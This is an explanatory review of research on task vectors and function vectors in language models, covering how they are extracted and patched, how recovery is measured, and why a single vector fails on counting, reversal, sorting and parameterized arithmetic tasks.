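# Why single task vectors fail on algorithmic and rule-based in-context tasks

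## What is a task vector, and how is its success measured?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the text "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow", although nothing in the prompt names the task. Each worked pair is a demonstration, and the last input, which has no answer, is the query. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations and a query, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the query.

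Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that for many simple tasks the demonstrations can go once the model has read them. They copied one vector out of the model while it processed a few-shot prompt and put it into a run on a zero-shot prompt, and the model did the task there too. They named it a task vector. (They borrowed the name from earlier work on directions in the space of a model's weights, which are a different thing. The vectors here are activations, the temporary values that a model computes while it runs.)

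### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an older open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 28 layers and uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. Because all layers read from and add to the same sum, researchers can copy a vector from the stream in one run into the stream of another, and the later layers can still use it.

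Two kinds of component do the adding. A multilayer perceptron works on each position by itself. Attention heads, of which GPT-J has 16 per layer, move information between positions: a head at the last token gives a weight to each earlier token and brings back a weighted mixture of what it finds there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the stream at the last token after layer ℓ as

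h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where m(ℓ) is the perceptron's output and a(ℓ, j) is the output of head j. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, so whatever the demonstrations contribute to the answer has to get there through attention heads. But those heads can look back at the demonstrations in every layer, and nothing in the design forces the information to arrive all at once.

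### How to extract a task vector

Hendel and colleagues proposed that, in practice, the model works in roughly two stages. In the lower layers, a learning stage turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ. In the upper layers, an application stage uses θ and the query x to produce the answer, without using S again. If T is the whole model, A the learning stage and f the application stage, the proposal is T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)). Their procedure tests this by separating the two stages.

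Extracting a task vector begins with a few-shot prompt that ends in a dummy query, an input of the right kind that is unrelated to the test item. If the test item is "Corn", for example, the demonstrations might be followed by "Plum →". The dummy query matters because the residual stream at the final arrow picks up information about the word just before it. If that word were "Corn", the vector could contain part of the answer, and a success would be little evidence that the vector encodes the task. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query to make the vector independent of it, but that performed poorly.

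The task vector θ is the residual stream at that final arrow after some layer L. More generally, it comes from the last separator token before the answer, such as a colon in question-and-answer prompts.

The experimenter then runs the model separately on the bare prompt "Corn →". At layer L, the experimenter patches the stream at the arrow by overwriting it with θ, then lets the model finish. Overwriting erases everything the lower layers computed at that position, so it does not matter which token is there. The stream at "Corn" remains intact, and the upper layers can attend to it as usual. Because the prompt contains no demonstrations, the upper layers can use only θ and the query.

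The choice of layer L also affects accuracy. If L is too early, the model has not yet worked out the task, and if L is far too late, too few layers remain to carry the task out. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set, meaning queries set aside for this purpose, and chose the most accurate. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of quite different sizes. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, used the same method on Google's Gemma 3 models. For each model and task, they used eight demonstrations and 50 development queries, tried every third layer (every sixth in the largest model), and tested the best one on the remaining queries. A low score after such a search comes from the best layer tried, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain it.

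Hendel and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 tasks with one-token answers: letter manipulations, word translation, grammatical changes and factual links such as country to capital. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept around 80 to 90 percent of the few-shot accuracy. Zero-shot runs without the patch reached only 10 to 20 percent.

### How a function vector differs

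At about the same time, Todd and colleagues developed the function vector, a close relative of the task vector, by looking for the attention heads that carry the task to the last token. For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then took prompts with shuffled answers, so that the demonstrations no longer showed any rule, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many tasks. In GPT-J, they kept the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

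A function vector is added to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers, whereas a task vector replaces the whole stream at its layer. A task vector also contains everything in the stream at that point, while a function vector contains only the output of selected attention heads. This selection removes material unrelated to the task, but the same heads are used for every task, so if a task relies on another head, its function vector lacks that head's contribution.

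On six simple tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent and the much larger Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. Adding the averaged residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5 percent. This last result doesn't show how well task vectors work, because Hendel and colleagues overwrite the stream instead of adding to it, and they choose the layer by search.

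Later papers use the two names loosely. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) sums the outputs of selected heads, as Todd and colleagues do, but calls the result a task vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses "function vector" for the average residual stream on prompts with demonstrations minus the average on prompts without them, with no selection of heads. When two papers disagree about whether "the task vector" works for some task, they may have extracted different vectors, which is worth checking first.

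### The compression claim

Hendel and colleagues concluded from their results that in-context learning "functions by compressing a given training set into a single task vector", where the training set is the handful of demonstrations. This claim is much stronger than the claim that one can extract a useful vector, and most of the work that follows tests it in some way.

They also had evidence besides accuracy. Vectors from different demonstrations of the same task formed tight clusters, separate from those of other tasks, as one would expect if θ encodes the task rather than the particular examples. They also tested vectors for one task on prompts that demonstrated another. When the prompt showed the task of naming the next letter of the alphabet, the model did it with 92 percent accuracy. After they patched in a vector for capitalizing letters, the model gave the capital in 77 percent of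 cases, even though the prompt still contained the next-letter demonstrations. With past-tense demonstrations and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form in 95 percent of cases. So for these tasks the upper layers seem to rely on the vector and hardly at all on the demonstrations.

The qualification *for these tasks* matters, and the paper makes it too: its limitations section lists arithmetic reasoning and answers of more than one token as open cases, and says that complex tasks may need something more elaborate than one vector. The patching method also limits what the results can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an activation from an intact run into an impoverished one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The zero-shot test measures sufficiency.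 A success shows that one vector can be enough, but the model may ordinarily use other routes as well. A failure shows that this vector, in this place, was not enough, and leaves open whether a better one would be (some later work trains the vector directly instead of extracting it).

Later work has tried to explain how demonstrations are compressed into a single vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors, one from each demonstration, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 between the two. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a patched task vector acts like one demonstration blended from all the originals. If they are right, the compression loses information needed for some tasks, because those tasks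 take more than one demonstration to specify.

### Recovery

To say that a vector works or fails, one needs a scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual one for patching experiments. They run the model on a clean prompt, on a corrupted prompt, and on the corrupted prompt with one activation restored from the clean run. They then rescale the result so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full restoration. For task vectors the few-shot prompt takes the place of the clean one and the zero-shot prompt that of the corrupted one. With accuracy as the measure, this gives

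recovery = (patched − zero-shot) / (few-shot − zero-shot)

Suppose a model gets 10 percent of queries right with no demonstrations, 90 percent with eight demonstrations, and 50 percent with no demonstrations but the task vector patched in. The vector restores 40 of the 80 points that the demonstrations add, so recovery is 50 percent.

Many papers report a simpler number, patched accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy. The "80 to 90 percent" reported by Hendel and colleagues is such a ratio, and Li and colleagues also use one. In the invented example, it is 50/90, or 56 percent. The ratio and recovery are equal when zero-shot accuracy is zero, and close when it is low. In the experiments of Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 13B averaged 15 percent zero-shot, 79 percent patched and 87 percent few-shot across all 18 tasks, which gives a ratio of 91 percent and a recovery of 90 percent. On single tasks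 the two measures can differ greatly, because the ratio includes what the model could already do without the patch.

The table shows both numbers, calculated for four of the cases in Hendel and colleagues and one from *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). That paper also applies task vectors to harder material, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

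| Source | Model and task | Zero-shot | Patched | Few-shot | Plain ratio | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | GPT-J, last item of a list | 24% | 64% | 100% | 64% | 53% |
| Hendel and colleagues | GPT-J, previous letter | 10% | 36% | 42% | 86% | 81% |
| Hendel and colleagues | GPT-J, next letter | 16% | 100% | 86% | 116% | 120% |
| Hendel and colleagues | LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 50% |
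| Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, GPQA | 26.3% | 25.8% | 24.2% | 106% | 25% |

A low patched accuracy means little without the few-shot accuracy for comparison, because a vector made from demonstrations can hardly be expected to carry an ability that they did not produce. On the previous-letter task, GPT-J reaches only 42 percent with the demonstrations in its prompt and 36 percent with the vector, and the vector restored four fifths of the gain from the demonstrations. On the task of giving the last item of a list, patched accuracy is nearly twice as high, but the vector lost almost half of the gain. The comparison matters most for hard algorithmic tasks, on which small models often do poorly even with examples.

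Recovery deserves much weight only when few-shot accuracy is well above zero-shot accuracy, because the formula divides by the gap between them. LLaMA 30B could already pick the first item of a list without demonstrations, so its gap is only four points, and two points more or less in the patched run would have moved recovery to 100 percent or to zero. On GPQA, the demonstrations made Llama 3.2 slightly worse, and the patch also made it worse, but by less. Dividing one negative change by the other gives a recovery of 25 percent, which is meaningless.

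The baseline also depends on the wording of the zero-shot prompt. "Corn →" gives no hint of the task, but Nadaf's prompts include phrases such as "The opposite of X is", which give the model some of the information that a vector would otherwise have to supply. Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, which also complicates the comparison. Few-shot accuracy on those queries is 100 percent by construction, so their patched accuracy is already a fraction of few-shot accuracy. GPT-J's patched accuracy of 57.5 percent corresponds to a recovery of 55 percent.

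Finally, accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. A vector that raises the right token from a very low rank to second place gets no credit, so *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises using at least one continuous measure. Xiong and colleagues do this in part of their analysis by computing a fraction of the same form from the log-likelihood of the output. The problem grows with the length of the answer. If a model reverses a list but gets one word wrong, a strict comparison of the whole output scores it the same as gibberish. Li and colleagues instead score each word separately and average the scores.

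## On which algorithmic tasks does a single vector fail?

A single vector works on the first tasks that researchers called algorithmic. Hendel and colleagues included six of these among their 18 tasks: giving the first or last item of a list of letters, giving the next or previous letter of the alphabet, and changing a letter to upper or lower case. Failures appeared later, when other groups tested counting, reversing lists, removing duplicates and sorting. All of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. Patching requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most of the strongest models, so it is unknown whether a single vector would also fail on these tasks in those models.

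### Tasks with one-token answers

The table shows accuracy on the six tasks for three sizes of LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. The first number in each cell is accuracy with a task vector and no demonstrations, and the second is few-shot accuracy.

| Task | Example | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | a,b,c → a | 98 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 98 / 100% |
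| Last item | a,b,c → c | 100 / 100% | 70 / 92% | 64 / 96% |
| Next letter | a → b | 94 / 88% | 100 / 94% | 98 / 96% |
| Previous letter | b → a | 52 / 53% | 34 / 50% | 56 / 80% |
| To lowercase | A → a | 74 / 100% | 94 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| To uppercase | a → A | 60 / 100% | 94 / 100% | 90 / 100% |

Most of these vectors do nearly as well as the demonstrations, and the remaining gaps don't follow the task in any obvious way. The vector for picking the last item works perfectly in the smallest LLaMA but loses about a third of the gain in the largest, while the one for uppercase does better in the largest than in the smallest. In Pythia 12B, from another developer, both tasks reach 98 percent. In Dong and colleagues' own algorithmic category, a task vector in an otherwise bare prompt averaged 85 percent, compared with 14 percent without the vector and 82 percent for an ordinary prompt with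 two demonstrations.

These tasks are easy partly because the answer is a single token. The model predicts it from the position that the experimenter patched, so the vector acts directly on the whole answer. In a longer answer, only the first token comes from that position. The model predicts each later token from an unpatched position, where it can use the vector only by attending back to the patched position in the layers above the patch.

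But these tasks also need very little computation. The model has to pick out one letter or look up what goes with it, and never has to combine several parts of the query. To find out whether answer length or the amount of computation matters, we would want a task with a short answer that needs more computation, such as counting, and one with a long answer that needs hardly any, such as capitalizing a whole sequence of letters.

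### Counting

Li and colleagues tested 14 simple tasks on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In two of the tasks, the model must count the words in a list of only three that belong to a given category. Given "snake, gold, indigo", it should answer "two", the number of colours. Given "lime, newt, bunny", it should answer "one", the number of fruits. The answers are as short as those in the 2023 tasks.

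They extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations. On the 12 other tasks, vectors from longer prompts worked better, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with few-shot accuracy. On the two counting tasks, more demonstrations substantially improved the models' few-shot accuracy, but the vectors did not improve as much. With 32 demonstrations, patched accuracy was still less than half of few-shot accuracy in all three models.

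Even that may overstate how well the vector works, because the answer to a counting query is one of a few number words. If a vector only restricts the model's answers to "one", "two" or "three", and the three are equally common, the model will get about a third of the queries right by guessing.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, report a result that looks very similar on ANLI, a benchmark where the model must decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0 percent without demonstrations, presumably because it doesn't give any of the three labels. It scores 44 percent with ten demonstrations and 33 percent with a task vector. Recovery is therefore 75 percent, although 33 percent is about what random guessing among the three labels would give.

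Task vectors worked on two tasks similar to the counting task. In one, the model gives the position of the colour or fruit in a list of three words, so that "monkey, oryx, white" gives "third". In the other, it gives the number of letters in a word, so that "negotiate" gives "9". The position task uses the same sort of list as the counting task and also has a short, number-like answer, so neither the list nor the type of answer can be why counting fails. The difference is that the model only has to find one word to give its position, but has to check every word and combine the results to count.

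Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs more state tracking, which means updating an intermediate result such as a running count. They leave open whether the model never condenses that process into the vector, or the vector contains what is needed but fails to restart the process in the bare prompt. Finding a word's length is also a kind of counting, but it may not contradict their suggestion, because a model could have learned the lengths of common words as it has learned capital cities, and would then only need to look the number up.

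The same two counting tasks failed in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But in Qwen3, translating English words into French and choosing the first of five items also fell below half of few-shot accuracy. Neither task needs a running count, so vectors can evidently fail for reasons unrelated to how algorithmic a task is, and a failure in one family of models is weak evidence about the task.

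For translation, part of the reason may be the prompt format. Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors for English-to-French translation from Qwen3 8B with three formats. Few-shot accuracy stayed between 66 and 69 percent, but the vector reached 49 percent when the prompt labelled each pair "Input" and "Output", 33 percent with "Q" and "A", and 5 percent with a plain arrow. Li and colleagues use "Q" and "A", and in that format the vector gets just under half of few-shot accuracy. The format cannot explain everything, because in Qwen3 4B the vector reached 41 percent with the same labels, compared with 68 percent for few-shot prompting. Still, changing the labels can determine whether the vector succeeds on an easy task, even when few-shot accuracy barely changes. The counting result looks more robust because it appears in both families.

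### Reversing and removing duplicates

Xiong and colleagues built three tasks with longer answers from the same kind of input, a random sequence of 5 to 12 space-separated letters between *a* and *h*. In Uppercase, the model capitalizes every letter. In Reverse, it writes the sequence backwards. In Deduplicate, it keeps only the first occurrence of each letter, so that "g e h d h h" becomes "g e h d". They used instruction-tuned models, eight demonstrations and 128 test sequences per task, and scored each answer as a whole.

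They tried every layer for the task vector. Zero-shot accuracy was 0 percent on all three tasks in all four models, so recovery (in brackets in the table) is patched accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy.

| Task | Model | Few-shot | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | Qwen3 4B | 100% | 92.2% (92%) | 94.5% (95%) |
| Uppercase | Qwen3 8B | 100% | 94.5% (95%) | 98.4% (98%) |
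| Uppercase | Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 86.7% (87%) | 93.8% (94%) |
| Uppercase | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 88.3% (88%) | 50.8% (51%) |
| Reverse | Qwen3 4B | 43.8% | 1.6% (4%) | 0.0% (0%) |
| Reverse | Qwen3 8B | 67.2% | 9.4% (14%) | 21.1% (31%) |
| Reverse | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9% | 0.8% (4%) | 1.6% (7%) |
| Reverse | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 6.3% (13%) | 6.3% (13%) |
| Deduplicate | Qwen3 4B | 24.2% | 0.0% (0%) | 16.4% (68%) |
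| Deduplicate | Qwen3 8B | 76.6% | 9.4% (12%) | 57.0% (74%) |
| Deduplicate | Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 2.3% (7%) | 2.3% (7%) |
| Deduplicate | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 2.3% (6%) | 2.3% (6%) |

Uppercase is a useful control because it has the same letters and format as Reverse and Deduplicate, and its answers are as long as those of Reverse and longer than most of those of Deduplicate. The task vector still keeps at least 87 percent of few-shot accuracy on Uppercase, yet it fails on counting, where the answer is one token, so answer length alone does not determine whether a single vector works. In Uppercase, the model can capitalize each letter without knowing what comes before or after it, whereas in Reverse it must keep its place in the sequence, and in Deduplicate it must track which letters it has already seen.

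On Reverse and Deduplicate, the task vector never recovers more than 14 percent, and some of that may not be evidence of the task. If all lengths from 5 to 12 are equally common, about 4 percent of random sequences from eight letters contain no repeated letter, and for those the correct Deduplicate answer is the input itself. Unless the test set excludes such sequences, a model that only copied its input would score around 4 percent on Deduplicate. The four results of 2.3 percent on the Llama models, each three correct answers out of 128, are what one would expect from a model that does no better than copying.

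Xiong and colleagues used up to 64 demonstrations on Reverse in Llama 3.1 8B, but the task vector's accuracy improved only slightly and stayed far below few-shot accuracy. Unlike for translation, the result did not depend on the labels in the prompt. They ran Deduplicate on all four models in the three formats, and the best recovery was about 21 percent, in Llama 3.2 3B with the arrow.

Function vectors had more mixed results. They partly worked on Deduplicate in the Qwen models, so Xiong and colleagues' statement that the earlier methods generally fail on both tasks is too strong there. In Qwen3 8B, the function vector scored 57 percent, compared with 77 percent with demonstrations. Over ten random draws of demonstrations, the function vector averaged 56 percent and the task vector 7 percent, so the result was not due to a lucky set. The function vector also did better in Qwen3 4B, averaging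 17 percent against the task vector's 1 percent. In the two Llama models, both kinds of vector scored near zero.

This exception limits what one can conclude from the other rows. If one vector can carry most of Deduplicate in Qwen3 8B, then removing duplicates can't be beyond the reach of every single vector, at least in that model, and the task vector's 9 percent must owe something to how it was made or where it went in. Reverse is the more stubborn case. Its best result with either kind of vector is 31 percent recovery, again with the function vector in Qwen3 8B. (The method that Xiong and colleagues themselves propose adjusts the output of every attention head instead of adding one vector, and it gets 60 percent accuracy there.)

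Even with eight demonstrations, Llama 3.2 3B reverses only 28 of 128 sequences correctly, or 22 percent. A recovery of 4 percent there means one correct answer, and one or two more would double or triple it. The results for Qwen3 8B deserve more weight because that model can mostly do both tasks, so there is a large gain for the vector to restore.

Nadaf tested a related task, reversing the letters of a single word, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was one of three letter-level tasks on which Nadaf had predicted function vectors would fail. The prediction was wrong for the other two. Function vectors reached 36 to 78 percent across the six models on giving a word's first letter. On capitalizing a word, they reached 41 to 87 percent in the Llama and Gemma models, but only 3 to 9 percent in the two Mistral models. Reversing a word was the hardest, at 3 to 39 percent.

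These figures are accuracies, not recoveries, and I would not count the last one as strong evidence against the vector. The models process words as tokens rather than letters, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the models' own difficulty with spelling words backwards.

### Why some reversals worked

Li and colleagues also tested reversal, and their results look better. The model had to reverse a list of three or five words, so that "donut, sad, who" becomes "who, sad, donut", or shift the list by moving its first word to the end. Overall, vectors did substantially worse on longer answers than on short ones, but on some of the tasks that rearrange a whole list, the patched vector still guided the model through the later words of the answer. It did worst on prompts that ask for a different task on each word, where it typically supported only the first output. The paper shows these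 results in charts without printing the scores for each task, so they can't be compared exactly with those of Xiong and colleagues. The two results need not conflict, because the set-ups differ considerably.

The most obvious difference is length, since the word lists have at most five items and the letter sequences have at least five. The items also differ. To reverse a list of distinct words, a model could find the word it has just written and copy the one before it. This shortcut becomes unreliable when an item repeats, and any sequence of more than eight letters between *a* and *h* must contain a repeat. Nobody has shown that the models use this method, but if they do, the letter sequences would be harder for a reason that has little to do with reversal itself.

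Scoring matters at least as much, because Li and colleagues give credit word by word, while Xiong and colleagues require the whole sequence to be right. Suppose a model gets each letter of an eight-letter sequence right 95 percent of the time with demonstrations and 75 percent of the time with a vector. If the errors are independent, it will get the whole sequence right 66 percent of the time with demonstrations and 10 percent with the vector. Those numbers are very close to the actual results for Reverse in Qwen3 8B. The vector would keep 79 percent of few-shot accuracy when scored letter by letter, which would count as a success, but only 15 percent when scored by whole sequences, which counts as a clear failure.

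The calculation shows that the choice of score could produce the whole disagreement, but it doesn't estimate what the Qwen model did, because it assumes that errors are independent. A real model that loses its place tends to get everything after that point wrong. Scoring by item also gives some credit on the reversal task for copying the list unchanged. Copying a three-word list gets the middle word right and scores 33 percent, and copying a five-word list scores 20 percent. On the shift task, copying a list of distinct words scores zero, so a good score there is better evidence that the vector has carried the rule.

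The experiments also differ in their prompt labels and models. Li and colleagues used Gemma models without instruction tuning for their main results. Together, the results suggest that a single vector can sometimes carry the rearrangement of a short list of words but mostly fails to produce a fully correct reversal of a longer sequence with repeats. Testing both kinds of list on one model, and scoring each in both ways, would show how much of the difference is real.

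### Sorting

The main evidence on sorting comes from a much broader survey. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) built QuiteAFew, a dataset of 3,096 tasks with at least 30 input-output pairs each. They started from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and used a Qwen model to discard instructions that allowed fewer than 30 meaningfully different inputs or whose answers it could not clearly check. Two Qwen models then wrote the pairs.

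The dataset groups tasks by the first word of the instruction, such as "generate" (193 tasks), "rewrite" (178) or "classify" (125), and more than half of the tasks fall under "other". The categories reflect how a task is worded rather than the computation it needs, and none is specific to sorting.

Many of the tasks have no single correct output, so a language model gave every answer two grades from 0 to 10, one for format and one for correctness. On a sample of 50 answers, its grades agreed closely with those of a human annotator. Tikhonov and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on each task ten times, using six demonstrations, a dummy query and a test query each time, and averaged the grades. Li and colleagues searched for the best layer for each task, but Tikhonov and colleagues used one fixed layer per model, layer 15 of 32 in Llama and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen. Their results will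 therefore somewhat understate how well task vectors work on tasks whose best layer is a different one.

They then plotted each task as a point. Its height is the gain, the correctness grade with the task vector minus the zero-shot grade. Its horizontal position is the deficit, the few-shot grade minus the grade with the vector. The plot contains the same information as recovery, since the gain and the deficit add up to the gap between zero-shot and few-shot:

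recovery = gain / (gain + deficit)

A task that goes from 1 to 8 with the vector and reaches 9 with demonstrations has a gain of 7 and a deficit of 1, so its recovery is 88 percent. An advantage of plotting gain and deficit separately, instead of recovery alone, is that tasks on which demonstrations hardly help stay near the origin.

Tasks with a high gain and a small deficit include translating a sentence into French, assigning a topic to one of four classes and turning a sentence into a command. In the translation example, a single vector again handles a long answer well. The whole sentence comes out in French, and the only visible slip is "livre" (book) where the few-shot answer has "roman" (novel).

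At the other end, the model does some tasks well with demonstrations but hardly at all with the vector. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, the patched model only repeated the three words in different orders. When the task was to label each word of a sentence with its part of speech, it copied the sentence.

In Qwen3 8B, the single vector also fails on sorting lists, classifying several items at once, and matching entities to their attributes. Tikhonov and colleagues describe the tasks that work in that model as single-step transformations and the ones that fail as compositional, meaning they take several processing steps. Across the whole dataset, answers produced with the vector consistently scored higher on format than on correctness. The vector seems to convey the kind of answer required more reliably than the method for finding it, which would also fit the model guessing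 a number word on the counting tasks.

The evidence that single task vectors fail on sorting is weaker than the evidence for counting and reversal. Tikhonov and colleagues cite sorting as an example of failure but give no separate score for it. Sorting also combines two possible difficulties, comparing the items and writing them all out in order. The tasks that Todd and colleagues released with their function vectors could help separate these, because some require only the alphabetically first or last word from a list of three or five. If a vector worked on those tasks but failed on full sorting, that would suggest the difficulty lies in writing out the list. Park and colleagues tested plain vectors on Llama 3.1 8B with a set of 57 tasks that includes these, but they report only averages for the whole set. The average was 59 percent with a task vector and 33 percent with a function vector,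 compared with 10 percent with no demonstrations and 77 percent with ten.

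## What does a vector carry when the rule is arithmetic?

A rule such as "add 7" has two parts, an operation (adding) and a parameter (7). A vector extracted from demonstrations of the rule could carry both parts, one of them, or neither. If it carries only the operation, the patched model may well answer with a number, but it cannot distinguish "add 7" from "add 12". Most of the tasks so far could not show whether a vector lacks the parameter, because their rules have none. The next-letter and previous-letter tasks are shifts by one place, which a model could do from its memory of the alphabet without representing a number.

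### Adding a constant

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B five demonstrations of adding k to a number, with inputs from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. A query such as "45 →" does not specify k, so a vector that produces correct answers for all thirty values must contain k. The model got 87 percent right with the demonstrations in its prompt.

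Function vectors made in the usual way did badly here, reaching 5 percent accuracy with the ten highest-scoring heads and 31 percent with the top 33. Todd and colleagues had found that accuracy levels off at around ten heads on most of their tasks.

Hu and colleagues then used optimization to choose the heads. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient between 0 and 1, added up the heads' average outputs with those weights, and injected the sum into zero-shot prompts. They optimized the coefficients to make the correct answers more likely while keeping most coefficients at or near zero. Thirty-three heads ended up with substantial coefficients, and the unweighted sum of their outputs reached 85 percent, almost as high as with demonstrations. The optimization used only 25 of the 30 values of k. On the other five, the weighted vectors reached 87 percent, compared with 92 percent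 with demonstrations.

Hu and colleagues also worked out which of these heads carry k. For a given head, they replaced its average output for one value of k with its average over all values. This keeps whatever the head contributes to every add-k prompt and removes what is specific to k. After they did this to 30 of the 33 heads, accuracy was still 79 percent, so the other three carry most of the information about k. All three are in layers 13 and 15. When they averaged out k in only those two layers, accuracy fell to 5 percent. They suspect many of the remaining heads supply the format, for example that the answer should be a number.

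A function vector can therefore keep the operation but lose the parameter k if the heads selected to build it don't include the three important ones. The model also uses these three heads when the demonstrations are present, since averaging out k in them cut five-shot accuracy from 87 to 43 percent. The remaining half of the accuracy must come through other routes.

Within each of the three heads, k takes up only six of 128 dimensions. Some of these rise and fall as k grows, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and together give the last digit of k. Others, with periods of 25 and 50, give its rough size. When Hu and colleagues kept only these six dimensions in each head, accuracy dropped by three points, to 76 percent.

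*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler encoding in a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer trained only on adding constants. The task vectors for different constants lie almost exactly on a straight line, in order of size, and mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest constants makes the model add an amount in between. This shows that one vector can encode a number on a continuous scale, but it doesn't show that large models encode numbers this way, because the small model had nothing else to learn.

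Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison of head selections on three other models.

| Model | Five demonstrations | Vector, heads chosen by optimization | Vector, heads chosen as in Todd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 87% | 85% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50% | 62% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 34% | 12% |

In the two smaller Llama models, the vector does better than the demonstrations, perhaps because it averages over a hundred prompts and so is less noisy than any one of them. Qwen is the exception. Using the optimizer's exact weights instead of a plain sum raises its accuracy from 34 to 61 percent, still far below 91 percent. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so most of its answers take more than one token, which may be part of the difficulty.

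### Shifting months

An experiment published online in 2026 produced vectors that passed the usual checks while computing the wrong function. It tested Llama 3.2 3B on shifting a month forward by k places, for k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, "March" gives "June" and "November" gives "February". The experimenters used the method of Todd and colleagues to extract function vectors from six sets of prompts. One set drew its demonstrations from all twelve months, one from nine months, and the other four from runs of six or four consecutive months. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the narrower sets repeated the same few months.

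Each vector passed three checks. First, the model could do the task from the demonstrations in every set. Second, the vector was stable. The experimenters extracted each vector twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Third, injecting the vector into a zero-shot prompt helped. Even for the set that turned out worst, it made the correct answer 3.3 times as probable and raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

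Then they looked at which months the model produced. Many of the wrong answers were neighbours of the month in the query. For example, when asked to shift April by six, the model would give March or May. To measure this, they subtracted the share of neighbours from the share of correct answers. This margin is +1 if the model always shifts by k and −1 if it always gives a neighbour. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the two kinds of answer are hard to tell apart.

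| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

With the September-to-December vectors, 95 percent of the answers were neighbouring months, split about evenly between the one before and the one after. The bad vectors looked better on the first two checks. Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift was higher in all four narrow sets than in the two broad ones, and the vectors from narrow sets were slightly more stable.

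The third check was misleading because it averaged over all twelve shifts, so accuracy could triple while the vectors failed on nine of them. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the query, which is correct only when k is 0, or one time in twelve (0.08). With the September-to-December vectors, almost no answers were correct for shifts from 2 to 10. Nearly all of the 0.26 must therefore come from shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is the query month or one of its neighbours. Correct answers on those three shifts alone would give an accuracy of 0.25.

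The experimenters' conclusion that these vectors ignore k completely seems a little too strong. If a vector made the model pick the month before or after at random, whatever k was, it would be right half the time on shifts of 1 and 11 and never on 0. Its average accuracy across all shifts would be 0.08, no better than with no vector. To reach 0.26, the vectors for 0, 1 and 11 must each do roughly the right thing. The vectors therefore seem to contain some information about k, enough to pick out the three easiest shifts.

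Failure to learn the task does not explain these results, because the model shifted months correctly from the same demonstrations, including months that did not appear in them. The vectors were not reproducing memorized pairs either, because every answer they produced for the four months in the demonstrations was a neighbour. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tested gave any narrow-set vector a positive margin.

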